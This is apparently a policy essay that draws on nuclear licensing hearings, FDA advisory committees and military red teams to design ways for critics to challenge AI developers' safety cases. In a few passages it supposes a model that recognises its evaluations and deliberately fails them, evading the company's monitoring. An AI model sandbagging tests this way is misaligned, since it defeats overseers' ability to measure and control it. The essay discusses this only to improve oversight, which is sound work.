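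In Britain, anyone can comment on a reactor design before a company builds it. In a process called generic design assessment, the Office for Nuclear Regulation and the environmental regulators examine a design over several years, often before anyone has applied to build it at a particular site. The reactor vendor publishes its safety submission online, leaving out commercially sensitive and security information, and has to reply to comments from the public. The regulators see the comments and replies, and can take up any point they think worth pursuing.

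This is close to a duty to respond with no judge. A retired engineer in another country can point out a mistake without proving where they live, while the vendor still has time to change the design. But nobody rules on whether the vendor's reply is adequate, and the engineer can't appeal. A vendor could answer a difficult question with a polite paragraph and a reference to a long document.

Objections that the British regulators raise themselves have much more power than public comments. The regulators cannot approve a design until the vendor resolves the most serious kind, called a "regulatory issue". In 2009 they raised one about the EPR, a large reactor designed by the French companies EDF and Areva. They thought the computer systems that ran the reactor were too closely connected to those that would shut it down in an emergency, so one fault might disable both. The companies changed the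 design and added a backup safety system that did not depend on computers. A public comment can have the same effect only if a regulator adopts it.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations. The order set a limit of 18 months for a final decision on a new reactor and one year for a decision on whether an existing one can keep running. It also told the agency to consider the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety, and to streamline its public hearings. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress had already asked for faster decisions.

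The first changes were small. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes how in November 2025 the NRC rescinded some procedural rules that it considered duplicative or inconsistent with the law. The main proposal came in March 2026, and the NRC adopted a softened version on 30 October. It applies to hearings that the agency announces from 3 December 2026. There are now three tracks:

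| Track | Typical case | Time to request a hearing | Target for finishing, counted from the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | A new reactor without an already approved design | 60 days | 262 days |
| Focused | Most licence renewals | 45 days | 217 days |
| Expedited | Small increases in a reactor's power | 30 days | 147 to 162 days |

The hearing on the evidence now normally begins as soon as a board admits a contention, while the staff are still reviewing the application. The board then has 135 days to decide a standard case and 110 days to decide a focused one, and can take longer only in extraordinary circumstances. The staff no longer have to compile a file of relevant documents for the parties. Parties have 20 days to petition the commissioners for review, down from 25.

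According to Gayed, the rule does not change who has standing or make contentions harder to admit. The NRC had proposed requiring petitioners to present more of their evidence at the start, but dropped this after receiving comments. It also gave boards 10 to 20 more days for several decisions than it had first proposed. It expects annual spending on contested cases to fall from $59.9 million to $46.5 million.

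Starting early could help objectors, because changing a plan costs an applicant less in the third month than in the fifteenth. But objectors may have to argue their case before they can read the staff's safety review, which has often been the best independent source on an application. A group that wants to contest a licence renewal has 45 days to find an expert, read an application that can run to thousands of pages and draft contentions that meet all six requirements. Companies with permanent legal departments will find this easier. In its newsletter *Up & Atom*, the law firm Morgan Lewis expects the deadlines to require more effort early in a case but to make disputes shorter and more predictable.

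Not everyone who wanted faster licensing liked the March proposal. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group, supported quicker and more predictable hearings. But its *NRC Should Streamline Adjudications, not Shift the Burden* warned the agency against setting its hearing procedure while it was still rewriting other licensing rules.

The NRC also changed the hearings it must hold on some new reactors even when nobody objects. According to ExchangeMonitor's *NRC could hold mandatory hearings sooner* (2026), these hearings used to take place after the staff had finished their review, to confirm that it was adequate. NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) loosened the procedure in April. A later policy statement, described in Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026), emphasises early public participation.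 This may give the public a better chance to speak, but the commissioners lose an occasion to question their staff about the finished review.

In November the NRC narrowed the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent experts that advises the commissioners on reactor hazards. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee will concentrate on safety-significant issues, including those raised by "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change. It makes sense to use experts' limited time on new designs, but someone has to decide in advance which designs are new enough, and they can miss a new problem in an application that looks familiar.

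Nobody yet knows whether the reforms have made licensing less safe, because a defect missed in a shorter hearing could go unnoticed for years.

### What would carry over to AI

The threshold test is probably the most useful thing AI regulators could borrow. A critic who objects that a model recognised its tests and failed them on purpose would have to identify the claim in the safety case that depends on those tests, explain why the decision depends on that claim, and give some reason to think the model behaved this way. A published experiment in which a similar model did so might be enough, but a remark that AI is unpredictable would not. The company would know exactly what it had to answer, and critics could not overwhelm it with vague worries.

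Copying the 1989 test would be risky, however, because a critic who suspects the testers used an old version of the model may have no evidence to cite. It would be fairer to let critics ask a few factual questions before they have to support an objection, or to require less evidence when only the developer could have it.

The NRC's standing rule would make little sense for AI. A dangerous model could harm people anywhere, so distance from a data centre is a poor guide to who should have a say. A regulator could instead admit people for their expertise, or judge objections regardless of who made them, as the British comment process does.

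A neutral board of one lawyer and two technical members could also hear disputes over AI safety cases. The lawyer would keep the procedure fair, and the technical members would make it harder for either side to win with arguments that sound good but are wrong. Oyster Creek's judges could follow an argument about hundredths of an inch of steel. Neutral AI experts would be harder to find, but a permanent panel of judges would at least not depend on the company whose case it hears.

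A board can resolve some admitted objections without a full hearing. Under an existing procedure that the NRC considered using more widely, the parties submit written summaries of their arguments and evidence, and then argue orally. The board goes on to a full hearing only if there is a genuine dispute about specific facts, the decision probably depends on it, and a hearing is likely to resolve it. The last condition would be especially useful for AI, because a hearing could establish which version of a model the testers used, but not whether advanced AI will develop goals of its own. The NRC also asked whether to drop contentions and let people with standing submit comments, each of which would receive a decision. That would be simpler for scientists without lawyers, but could leave the judges with many more objections to answer.

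Nuclear hearings also rely on written standards that AI doesn't have. At Oyster Creek, the board treated 0.736 inches as the shell's settled minimum thickness, so the parties could argue about whether the shell would stay above that. AI has no comparable limit on how well a model may hide its actions, and a critic who says the company's tests are too easy is disputing the standard itself. In that respect, disputes about AI look more like the core-cooling hearings. It may be better to follow the AEC's example and hold one long hearing for the whole industry on a shared question, such as what counts as evidence that a model isn't failing tests on purpose. Objections to a particular model could then be much narrower.

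The timetable is the hardest part to copy. Oyster Creek had been running for more than 35 years when its owner applied for renewal, and an argument about measuring the steel every four years was still relevant when the case ended. Even the NRC's new expedited track takes about five months, and by the time a board ruled on the evidence about one AI model, the company might well have replaced it. A formal hearing would suit things that last longer, such as a testing method a company uses for several successive models, or a design decision it makes before training begins.

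## FDA advisory committees: advice that regulators may reject

The outside experts who advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on new drugs cannot block an approval, whereas a nuclear licensing board can refuse a licence, as one did at Byron. The experts question the company and vote in public, and then the FDA makes its own decision. It usually agrees with them, which seems to be good evidence that dissent can influence decisions without a veto, but two famous disputes, over drugs for muscular dystrophy and Alzheimer's disease, are much less encouraging.

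### From appointment to vote

The FDA picks the committee members, though scientific, trade and consumer organisations can nominate people. Section 505(n) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (U.S. Code, 2020) requires a mix of scientific fields, at least two specialists in the disease, a representative of consumers, and a representative of drug manufacturers that the decision does not directly affect. FDA staff can't vote. Permanent members generally serve for several years, while temporary members join particular meetings because of their expertise (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*). The FDA therefore chooses some of the voters when it already knows which drug they will judge.

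A member with a financial interest in the outcome normally needs a waiver to take part. The U.S. Code requires the FDA to publish the size and nature of the interest and its reasons for the waiver, generally at least 15 days before the meeting. In April 2025 the FDA said it would, where the law allows, stop drug company employees from serving as members.

Before the meeting, the company and the FDA's staff each write a briefing paper. FDA staff addressed their paper on the muscular dystrophy drug eteplirsen, *Briefing Memorandum to the Committee* (Dunn, Bastings and colleagues, 2016), to the members 16 days ahead. Members can compare the company's case with a review by people who have seen the company's data, whereas few critics of AI safety cases can see the developer's data. At the meeting, both sides present and take questions, and the public can usually speak.

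The FDA writes the questions for its advisory committees, normally including at least one for a vote, and the wording can limit what a vote means. The FDA asked two committees, each considering a different cancer drug, whether it should delay approval until trial results came in. Both said yes, and the FDA approved both drugs before the results arrived.

### What the FDA must write down

Within 90 days of a committee's recommendation, the responsible FDA official must review it and notify "the affected persons" of the final decision, or explain why there isn't one yet. The official must also document the decision, "including the rationale", but section 505(n) does not require a reply to each objection. An official could explain an approval at length without mentioning the argument that led most of the committee to vote against it.

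Other parts of the Act go further. The FDA must either send a drug with a new active ingredient to a committee before approving it or summarise in its letter to the company why it did not. Within 30 days of approving such a drug, it must publish its review documents, including a summary of disagreements with the company and within the review team, and of how the FDA resolved them. AI companies have no comparable duty to publish their internal disagreements.

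The FDA once pledged, as part of a transparency initiative, to explain why it had not followed a committee's advice. According to Pink Sheet's *US FDA to explain why some approval decisions differ from advisory panel*, the pledge seemed to cover approvals against advice but not rejections, and approvals matter more when a product is dangerous.

### Agreement is not influence

Two large studies have compared committee votes with FDA decisions. One, *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang et al., 2019), examined 376 voting meetings on drugs and other medical products from 2008 to 2015. The FDA departed from the committee's advice in 22% of cases, and was more likely to do so when the committee was divided. It was stricter than the committee in three-quarters of these cases and more lenient in the rest.

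Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, studied 409 meetings on drugs from 2010 to 2021. They could compare the vote with the FDA's action in 298 of them, and the two matched in 88%. In this study the FDA was more often the lenient side. Much of the difference comes from how long the researchers waited. Zhang and colleagues looked at what the FDA did within about a year, while Daval and colleagues also checked what it had done by November 2022:

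| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA agreed after one year | FDA agreed as of November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

The last column leaves out eight votes because the committee later voted again on the same drugs. In six of those cases, the committee voted no and then yes, and the FDA approved the drug. So the FDA eventually approved 26 of the 66 drugs that had received a no, but it had gone back to the committee on only six of those 26. Many of the other 20 approvals came years later, when there may have been new evidence, but the critics didn't get to say whether that evidence answered their objections.

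Votes about products already on the market are closest to an expert's warning about an AI model already in use, and the studies differ more on these votes. Brennan (2019), in *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, reports that Zhang and colleagues examined 27 such meetings. After 12 of them, the FDA failed to take a recommended safety measure, such as a new warning, within a year. Daval and colleagues, who covered only drugs and allowed the FDA more time to act, found that it followed 23 of 26 safety votes. The numbers are small, but perhaps the FDA often acts on such advice late.

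This agreement doesn't show that the committees changed the FDA's decisions. Daval and colleagues suggest that the advice may persuade the FDA, that the members may predict what it was going to do anyway, or that the FDA may organise the committee to favour the decision it wants. Most votes are also favourable, so an agency that approved all 207 new drugs in the last column of the table without reading the advice would have matched 71% of the votes.

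The delay after a no vote suggests more strongly that committees influence the FDA. Among drugs that the FDA eventually approved, the median time from vote to approval was 74 days after a yes vote and 700 days after a no vote. A no vote may give the FDA a reason to demand more evidence, but weak evidence could also cause both the no vote and the delay. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know what FDA officials thought before the meeting. Neither study had that information, but it is public for eteplirsen because a senior official appealed against the decision to approve the drug.

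### Eteplirsen: an appeal nobody would decide

Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle, and often die before they are 40. The company Sarepta designed the drug eteplirsen to help about 13% of patients make a shortened version of the protein. The FDA could grant "accelerated approval", which requires further trials afterwards, if the rise in dystrophin was reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The main study had 12 patients. Only four of them received a placebo, which they took for 24 weeks.

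In *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen*, Borio (2016), then the FDA's acting chief scientist, describes the agency's internal dispute over the drug. Janet Woodcock, the head of the FDA's drug centre, said she had been leaning towards approval as early as 2014. Ellis Unger, who led the office reviewing the drug, thought the evidence was too weak. In April 2016 the committee voted 7 to 6 against accelerated approval. Three of the six votes in favour came from the consumer representative and two patient representatives, so the other ten members voted 7 to 3 against.

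Nine days later, according to Unger, Woodcock made clear that she intended to approve the drug, though she had not yet seen drafts of the final reviews. Senior staff urged her to wait for data from another study. Those data showed an average rise in dystrophin of about 0.3% of the normal level. Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval* reports that Unger believed patients would need at least 10% of the normal level to benefit. Woodcock rejected any such threshold and decided in July to approve the drug.

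Unger then filed a 27-page appeal, *Agency Scientific Dispute* (2016). The board that heard it could examine only whether the drug centre had followed its procedures and listened to him. The board found that the centre had done both, and Unger conceded that there had been enough time for discussion. But Borio, who chaired the board, pointed out that Unger's scientific objection would not have received a substantive review under any formal process at any level. The board encouraged the FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, to review the science himself or ask a panel of experts to do so.

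Califf deferred to Woodcock, and the FDA approved eteplirsen in September 2016. According to BioCentury's *Califf gives rationale for deferring Sarepta decision* (2016), Califf later said his decision "ended up being procedural" because he didn't think a political appointee should decide on individual products. That is a reasonable principle, but it meant that, of the officials with the power to decide, only Woodcock, whose decision Unger was appealing, answered his scientific argument.

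Woodcock also answered Unger too early to take full account of his memo. She signed hers two days before he finished his, though she wrote in it that she had read his. She told the board she already knew his views. A member of the review team said her draft contained arguments the team had not seen before, about research the reviewer knew very well. The reviewer sent no comments, believing Woodcock had already decided.

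The duty to give reasons therefore doesn't seem to have changed the decision, but it did produce an unusually frank record. In her interview with the board, Woodcock said that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized", meaning that without an approval it would lack the money to keep studying eteplirsen and similar drugs. Readers can judge whether that belongs in a decision about whether a drug works. The FDA released documents from the dispute, and Califf's decision called for the retraction of a key study of the drug, as Retraction Watch's *Amid controversial Sarepta approval decision, FDA head calls for key study retraction* reports.

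The record had less effect on later decisions. Califf wrote that the "serious shortcomings" in eteplirsen's development should not set a broad precedent, according to Lincoln Daily News. But Sarepta soon sought approval for a similar drug, golodirsen, based on the same unproven marker. Pink Sheet's *With Sarepta’s Vyondys, US FDA Staff Saw Opportunity To Right Perceived Wrongs* reports that Unger resisted again and another official, Peter Stein, granted the company's appeal. Stein also complained that Sarepta had not carried out eteplirsen's follow-up trial on time.

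It is still hard to say who was right. *FDA-approved antisense oligonucleotide therapies for duchenne muscular dystrophy* summarises a larger study in which 79 boys took eteplirsen for 96 weeks. Their dystrophin was still below 1% of normal, but they lost walking ability and lung function more slowly than untreated patients in other studies. Because the researchers did not assign boys to treatment at random, the two groups may have differed in other ways.

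### Aducanumab: a reason the committee never saw

The committee opposed aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug made by Biogen, much more strongly. Biogen had stopped both of its large trials in March 2019 because they seemed likely to fail. After analysing more data, it concluded that a high dose had worked in one trial, though not in the other. In November 2020, 10 of the 11 committee members voted against the drug and one abstained, according to *Conventional Versus New Treatment*.

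The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021, although its advisory committee had objected that the trials did not show that the drug helped patients. Under accelerated approval, the trials didn't have to show that yet. The FDA relied instead on evidence that the drug reduced amyloid plaque in the brain, which it considered reasonably likely to predict a benefit. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer’s Disease* points out that the FDA had not asked the committee whether plaque was a good enough marker. The FDA could thus give a full written rationale for its decision without refuting the committee's objection, and the members had no chance to criticise the new argument.

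Three members resigned, and some of them said the process had "made a mockery" of their role. A month after the approval, the FDA narrowed the label to patients with early disease. Woodcock, by then acting commissioner, asked for an independent investigation of contacts between FDA officials and Biogen. Two House committees also investigated, and reported in December 2022 that the FDA had worked unusually closely with Biogen, including on a joint briefing document for the advisory committee. If so, the members never got an account from the FDA's staff that was fully separate from Biogen's.

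Dissent again failed to change the decision, but this time it probably had more effect afterwards. In 2022 Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, restricted coverage of the drug to patients in clinical trials. The same year Congress gave the FDA clearer power to require a follow-up trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Biogen announced in January 2024 that it was abandoning the drug. Insurers and politicians could easily see from the public vote of ten to none how little support the approval had among the FDA's own advisers. They also had other reasons to object, including the drug's price and the conflicting trials, so it is impossible to say how much the vote contributed.

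### Fewer meetings, then a partial return

The FDA can avoid the trouble of overruling a committee by not calling a meeting. Daval and colleagues counted 50 drug meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. Craven (2022) reports in *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* that the share of newly approved drugs that had gone to a committee fell from 59% to 6% in about a decade. This happened even though the FDA had to give a reason each time it approved a drug with a new active ingredient without consulting a committee. Some of the decline may be sensible, since meetings are expensive and many drugs raise no difficult questions.

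In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the drug centre, said the FDA "would like to get away" from meetings on individual drugs. KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* reports that he considered them a lot of work, and redundant now that the FDA publishes its rejection letters. He wanted committees to discuss general questions instead, such as how to measure whether a Duchenne drug works. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, replied that a rejection letter explains a decision the FDA has already made, whereas a meeting provides advice while it can still affect the decision. Rejection letters also don't help anyone who thinks the FDA was wrong to approve a drug.

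The FDA held only seven advisory committee meetings on drugs in 2025 and went against the committees' advice in three cases, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. It approved two drugs that the committees had opposed and rejected one that they had supported. Seven cases are too few to establish a trend. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, also convened panels of handpicked experts on antidepressants in pregnancy and on hormone therapy. The panels included little dissent, and critics called them one-sided.

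Tidmarsh seemed to soften his position and resigned in November 2025, and Makary resigned the following May. Votes on individual products have since resumed. In July 2026 a committee met to vote on treatments for Duchenne muscular dystrophy and melanoma, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*, a newsletter for regulatory professionals. In September the FDA (2026) called the committees a "cornerstone" of its work and began a nationwide search for new members. But Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner who made that announcement, has also resigned. *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) reports that Sara Brenner will replace him, so the policy could change again.

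Committees are not always the cautious side, either. *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) reports that another panel in July narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides, despite little evidence that they were safe or effective. FDA staff had raised concerns about conflicts of interest the week before. Whether outside experts restrain a regulator, or an AI company, depends partly on who chooses them.

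### If the developer has to answer

In drug approval, the regulator explains itself to the experts. Sarepta and Biogen had to persuade the FDA, but neither had to write a reply to the committee's vote. The proposal for AI would require the developer to answer the experts. A company that can release a model without a licence also makes the final decision, so it has the roles of both Sarepta and Woodcock. Woodcock was a regulator with 30 years' experience at the FDA, and critics still couldn't change her mind once she had decided. An executive with a release date would probably be harder to persuade.

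A rule for AI could prevent some of what went wrong in these two cases. Critics should see the developer's argument before executives announce a decision, because people stop offering detailed criticism when they think it is pointless. They should also get another chance to respond if the argument changes. Suppose critics of the hypothetical safety case show that the 50 caught attempts prove little, since the model may have failed on purpose. The company then stops relying on the tests and argues instead that its monitoring will catch any harm. That may be a good argument, but nobody outside the company has examined it, just as the committee had not examined the argument about amyloid plaque.

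The company also shouldn't decide whether to consult critics. Even the FDA, which has no product to sell, came to consult its committees on far fewer new drugs than before. A rule could require a review whenever a model reaches a certain level of capability, though someone would still have to choose the panel and the objections it puts to the company.

Finally, somebody other than the decision-maker has to judge the substance of the answer. Unger's appeal went through a board and a commissioner, but neither resolved the scientific question. An AI regulator that checked only whether a company had replied to its critics on time would repeat this mistake. It could instead hear the company and the critics before deciding and then publish its reasons, including why it rejected any serious objection, as the FDA does at its best.

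## Defence red teams: dissent by appointment

Ellis Unger fought the approval of eteplirsen because he thought it was a mistake. Armed forces also appoint people to object, whatever those people think. A red team is a group appointed to attack a plan, system or judgement from an opponent's or sceptic's point of view. AI companies and regulators might like this model because they could always find a critic with the right security clearance when they needed one. But laboratory experiments mostly favour critics who believe their own objections. Military history suggests that who picks the critics and what happens to their findings matter at least as much.

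### Mandate, access and reporting line

The Defense Science Board, a group of outside experts who advise the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed the Pentagon's red teams in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003). The board counts three jobs as red teaming: playing the enemy, arguing against a plan as devil's advocate, and giving independent judgement. Reviewing a safety case would mostly involve the last two. The board's chairman called the Pentagon's record with red teams "mixed at best".

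According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021), a red team's sponsor sets its question, its scope and, if necessary, its authority. The sponsor can therefore protect a plan by asking a narrow question. If an AI company asked a red team to check whether the code reviewer caught all 50 attempts, the team would not examine whether the model failed on purpose. Vague mandates are also a problem. Members of the Defense Science Board task force said that red teams they had served on rarely received a clear objective.

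The handbook recommends four to eight members, ideally six, and a mixture of specialists and clever people who don't know the subject. It advises forming a new team for each project rather than keeping a permanent one. The US Navy has done well with a permanent programme, which has looked since the early 1970s for ways an enemy could threaten American ballistic-missile submarines. Its staff can see the details of the submarine programme, and they answer to a senior official outside that programme's management who has the power to fix what they find. The Defense Science Board credits these principles, along with steady funding and competent people, for the programme's long life.

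Some red teams are deliberately given very little access. For more than ten years, the US missile defence agency asked small groups of young officers and engineers to design ways around its system using commercial software and ordinary machine tools, without any classified information. Several of their devices worked in flight tests, which showed what an unsophisticated enemy could do, though the board couldn't tell whether the missile defence programme had changed much as a result. Outsiders can test an AI company's safeguards in a similar way, but they can't find out which version of the model the company tested.

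Hardly anyone has to reply to a red team. The Defense Science Board says that a team needs "top cover", meaning support from leaders senior enough to ensure that its work is seriously considered, though not necessarily accepted. The UK Ministry of Defence tells sponsors to be prepared to act on the findings. Neither document calls for a written response. There may not even be a duty to publish the findings, because red teams usually report in confidence. The board lists leaking as one of the ways a red team can fail, because decision-makers stop trusting a team that leaks.

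US intelligence law is not much stronger. In the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*, Congress told the Director of National Intelligence to make someone responsible for ensuring that agencies carry out alternative or "red-team" analysis "as appropriate". That wording gives agencies a lot of discretion over when to do it, and the section doesn't require them to answer the findings. Two other sections are more interesting for AI. One requires someone who took no direct part in producing finished intelligence to review it regularly and check, among other things, whether the analysts separated evidence from assumptions. The other requires the director's office to name someone its analysts can approach about bias or political pressure, and who can arbitrate or start an inquiry.

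Formal red teams are slow and expensive, and the UK Ministry of Defence has partly moved away from them. The 2021 edition of its handbook mostly teaches people to challenge their own plans, which it calls a "red team mindset". This is probably sensible for everyday decisions, but it gives up the independence that made red teams attractive. Britain has kept some independent challenge at the top, where an Office of Net Assessment and Challenge was advising the Secretary of State for Defence directly as of 2023 (Modern Civil Service, *Skills*, 2023).

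The handbook also warns against devil's advocates whom nobody takes seriously. People ignore their criticism, yet become more confident in the plan because it seems to have survived a test.

### Team B and the choice of critics

In the mid-1970s, President Ford's board of outside intelligence advisers thought the official estimates understated the threat from Soviet nuclear forces. The board persuaded George Bush, then director of the CIA, to let outside experts examine the same secret data and see whether it supported different conclusions. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence described what happened in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978).

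Two of the three outside teams worked on technical questions. The committee thought they did well and that they and the government's analysts had discussed the issues properly. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives and is the one people usually mean by "Team B". It concluded that the Soviet Union was building forces to fight and win a nuclear war. The committee found that the choice of members had "predetermined" this conclusion, because they all came from one segment of opinion. The advisers who had complained about the official estimates had also helped to choose the teams.

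The intelligence agencies made things worse by sending fairly junior specialists to debate famous and articulate opponents. Someone then leaked a garbled account to the press. Senator Gary Hart called the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker. He also pointed out that the agencies could already record their dissent in the estimates, and thought Team B had intimidated people with more balanced views.

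Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that if you want to know why past estimates went wrong, it is reasonable to ask people who think they did. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had judged the procedure without asking which side was right about the Soviet Union. I think both points are fair.

The evidence on who was right is mixed. Pavel Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) disputes the first-strike threat, arguing that the outcome of a Soviet attack would have been too uncertain to bring any real political gain. *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, a commentary in the CIA's files, calls Team B's charge of consistent underestimation "far too simplistic" but accepts that analysts had put too little effort into understanding Soviet motives. Team B still has admirers, including the National Institute for Public Policy, whose *From the Archives* (2025)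 reprinted parts of the team's report and said that some of the faults it identified persist.

Critics who believe in their own objections can therefore write a powerful counter-case, but readers shouldn't mistake it for a neutral estimate. If a regulator appointed only people who think advanced AI is uncontrollable, it would learn very little from their verdict that a model is unsafe. Their specific arguments could still be useful, as some of Team B's technical criticisms were. The Senate committee wanted future panels to represent a broad range of views.

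A later commission, chaired by Donald Rumsfeld in 1998, came closer to this. It examined the intelligence agencies' data on foreign missiles and concluded that the threat could arrive sooner than the agencies expected. Its members, who included Richard Garwin, a physicist and long-standing critic of missile defence, were unanimous. The Defense Science Board thinks it perhaps influenced the management of missile defence more than any other outside red team. But Rumsfeld was Secretary of Defense by the time the board wrote this, and North Korea had fired a long-range rocket over Japan a few weeks after the commission reported, which must have helped to persuade people.

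### Millennium Challenge: new rules for the winner

In summer 2002, the US military spent $250 million on Millennium Challenge, an exercise meant to test new ideas about fast, high-technology warfare. Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, gives the fullest account of both sides. A blue team of 350 people played the United States, and a red team of 90, under the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper, played a hostile state in the Gulf. General Buck Kernan, who ran the exercise, promised "free play" and said that red could win.

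Van Riper expected the blue team to attack, so he struck first, with missiles and swarms of speedboats loaded with explosives. Within about ten minutes he sank 19 simulated ships, including an aircraft carrier. Kernan had real troops waiting to practise a landing within a 36-hour window, so he ordered the controllers to refloat the fleet. This was reasonable enough, because the exercise had other things to test and the blue team could apply what it had learned.

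The later restrictions are harder to defend. The controllers forbade red to shoot at the aircraft carrying blue's troops and told it to put its air defences in the open. They also bypassed Van Riper and gave orders to his chief of staff. Six days into the exercise, Van Riper gave up command and became an adviser.

Van Riper then recorded his objections in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). He rated how much each limitation would distort the assessment of the new ideas, from minor to significant. One set of rules let blue, but not red, start fighting at night. Blue also fired dozens more missile interceptors than it could have owned by 2007, when the scenario was set. After the attack on the fleet, the controllers counted only four ships as destroyed, none of them major warships, because blue needed the others to continue. He also reported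 a flaw in the simulation that had helped his own side, though correcting it saved only one ship.

Van Riper gave six copies of his report to senior leaders and, according to Zenko, never received any feedback. Officials meanwhile told the press that the exercise had validated all 11 of its major concepts. The command later admitted in its final report that it had constrained the red team until "the end state was scripted". The public waited years to read that report and even longer for Van Riper's. According to the National Security Archive's *"Rigged" War Game Exposed U.S. Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024), the Pentagon took eleven years to answer a request for his report and then released only part of it.

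Van Riper was an appointed critic, but his dissent was authentic because he was already a well-known sceptic of the ideas he was testing. He had the skill and motivation to find a serious weakness, and the exercise failed afterwards, when the people in charge reported the result. If they had had to answer his points one by one, they would have found it harder to say that everything had been validated.

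The exercise did influence some of the people who took part. General B. B. Bell, who commanded the blue team, said that Van Riper had "sunk my damn navy". Bell became an enthusiast for red teams and estimates that he later had at least 20 set up. But the command that ran the exercise never recovered its credibility, according to *Six Rules for Wargaming* (War on the Rocks, 2015), by two people involved in the red-teaming effort.

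### Israel's permanent devil's advocates

Before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt wouldn't start a war until it had the aircraft and missiles to strike deep inside Israel. Analysts explained away the troops gathering along the Suez Canal as an exercise. After the war, military intelligence set up a small department to argue against its own assessments. Its nickname, *Ipcha Mistabra*, is an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite is more likely".

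Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of Israel's military intelligence research division, describes the department in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007). Its officers were experienced and respected, and they wrote papers contradicting the prevailing view even when nobody thought a sudden change for the worse was likely. Their memos went straight to the director of military intelligence and the main decision-makers. An assigned critic could hardly be better placed, but Kuperwasser doesn't mention any duty for the recipients to reply.

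Fifty years later, Israeli intelligence largely believed that Hamas was deterred. After the attack of 7 October 2023, Israeli media reported that the department had questioned this belief in the preceding weeks. If so, the department did its job, but others failed to act on its warning. These reports warrant some caution because many officials had reasons to shift the blame, and outsiders don't know how often the department had raised false alarms. A permanent devil's advocate is also easy to discount because everyone knows its job is to disagree.

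But authentic dissent fared no better. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that an analyst in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, had warned that summer that a Hamas training exercise closely matched an attack plan Israel had obtained. She believed the warning and had evidence for it, but a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary. A duty to respond might have made him say what Hamas would have to do before he took the plan seriously, though he could have answered that badly too.

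### Two drafts of a letter

The Defense Science Board also describes dissent that changed a decision. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy had two messages from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In the first, Khrushchev offered to withdraw the missiles from Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. In the second, he also demanded that American missiles leave Turkey. The State Department drafted an answer to the second message. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, and the presidential adviser Theodore Sorensen wanted to ignore that message and answer the first.

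After a heated argument, the president sent the two men into another room to write their own version. He could then compare two finished letters, and he signed theirs. The letter didn't end the crisis by itself, because Robert Kennedy also privately assured the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey.

The board classes this as a red-team activity, though Robert Kennedy and Sorensen were hardly a formal red team. They already believed the objection that the president assigned them to argue. They also had full access to the evidence, no reason to fear for their jobs, and a reader who would decide within hours. Robert Kennedy was also the president's brother, and few critics of AI companies have such a close tie to the person in charge.

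More conventional red teams have changed decisions too. The US Air Force has one that assesses new technology and can pay for its own field tests. It told the Defense Science Board that it considers itself successful when its data change a development plan. In the example it gave, the Air Force limited initial production of a system, and a later upgrade led to a better product. This is the team's own account, but whether a plan changed is a fairly good test of influence because someone can check it.

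### Experiments on assigned and authentic dissent

Unlike cases such as these, experiments can, at least in principle, separate the effect of belief from other influences. Charles Schwenk, a management researcher, combined the results of earlier experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*. The experiments typically gave people a business or forecasting problem. Some participants received only an expert's recommendation, while others also received a critique of it. Dialectical inquiry, another approach, added a complete counter-plan based on opposite assumptions.

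Schwenk found that people did better with a devil's advocate's critique than with expert advice alone. Dialectical inquiry, which presents a full counter-case, showed no such clear advantage. An assigned critic therefore seems better than no critic, but a full counter-case isn't necessarily better than a list of good objections.

David Schweiger and colleagues (1986) had 120 business students work on a strategy problem in groups. Groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry produced better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, but the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and keener to go on working together.

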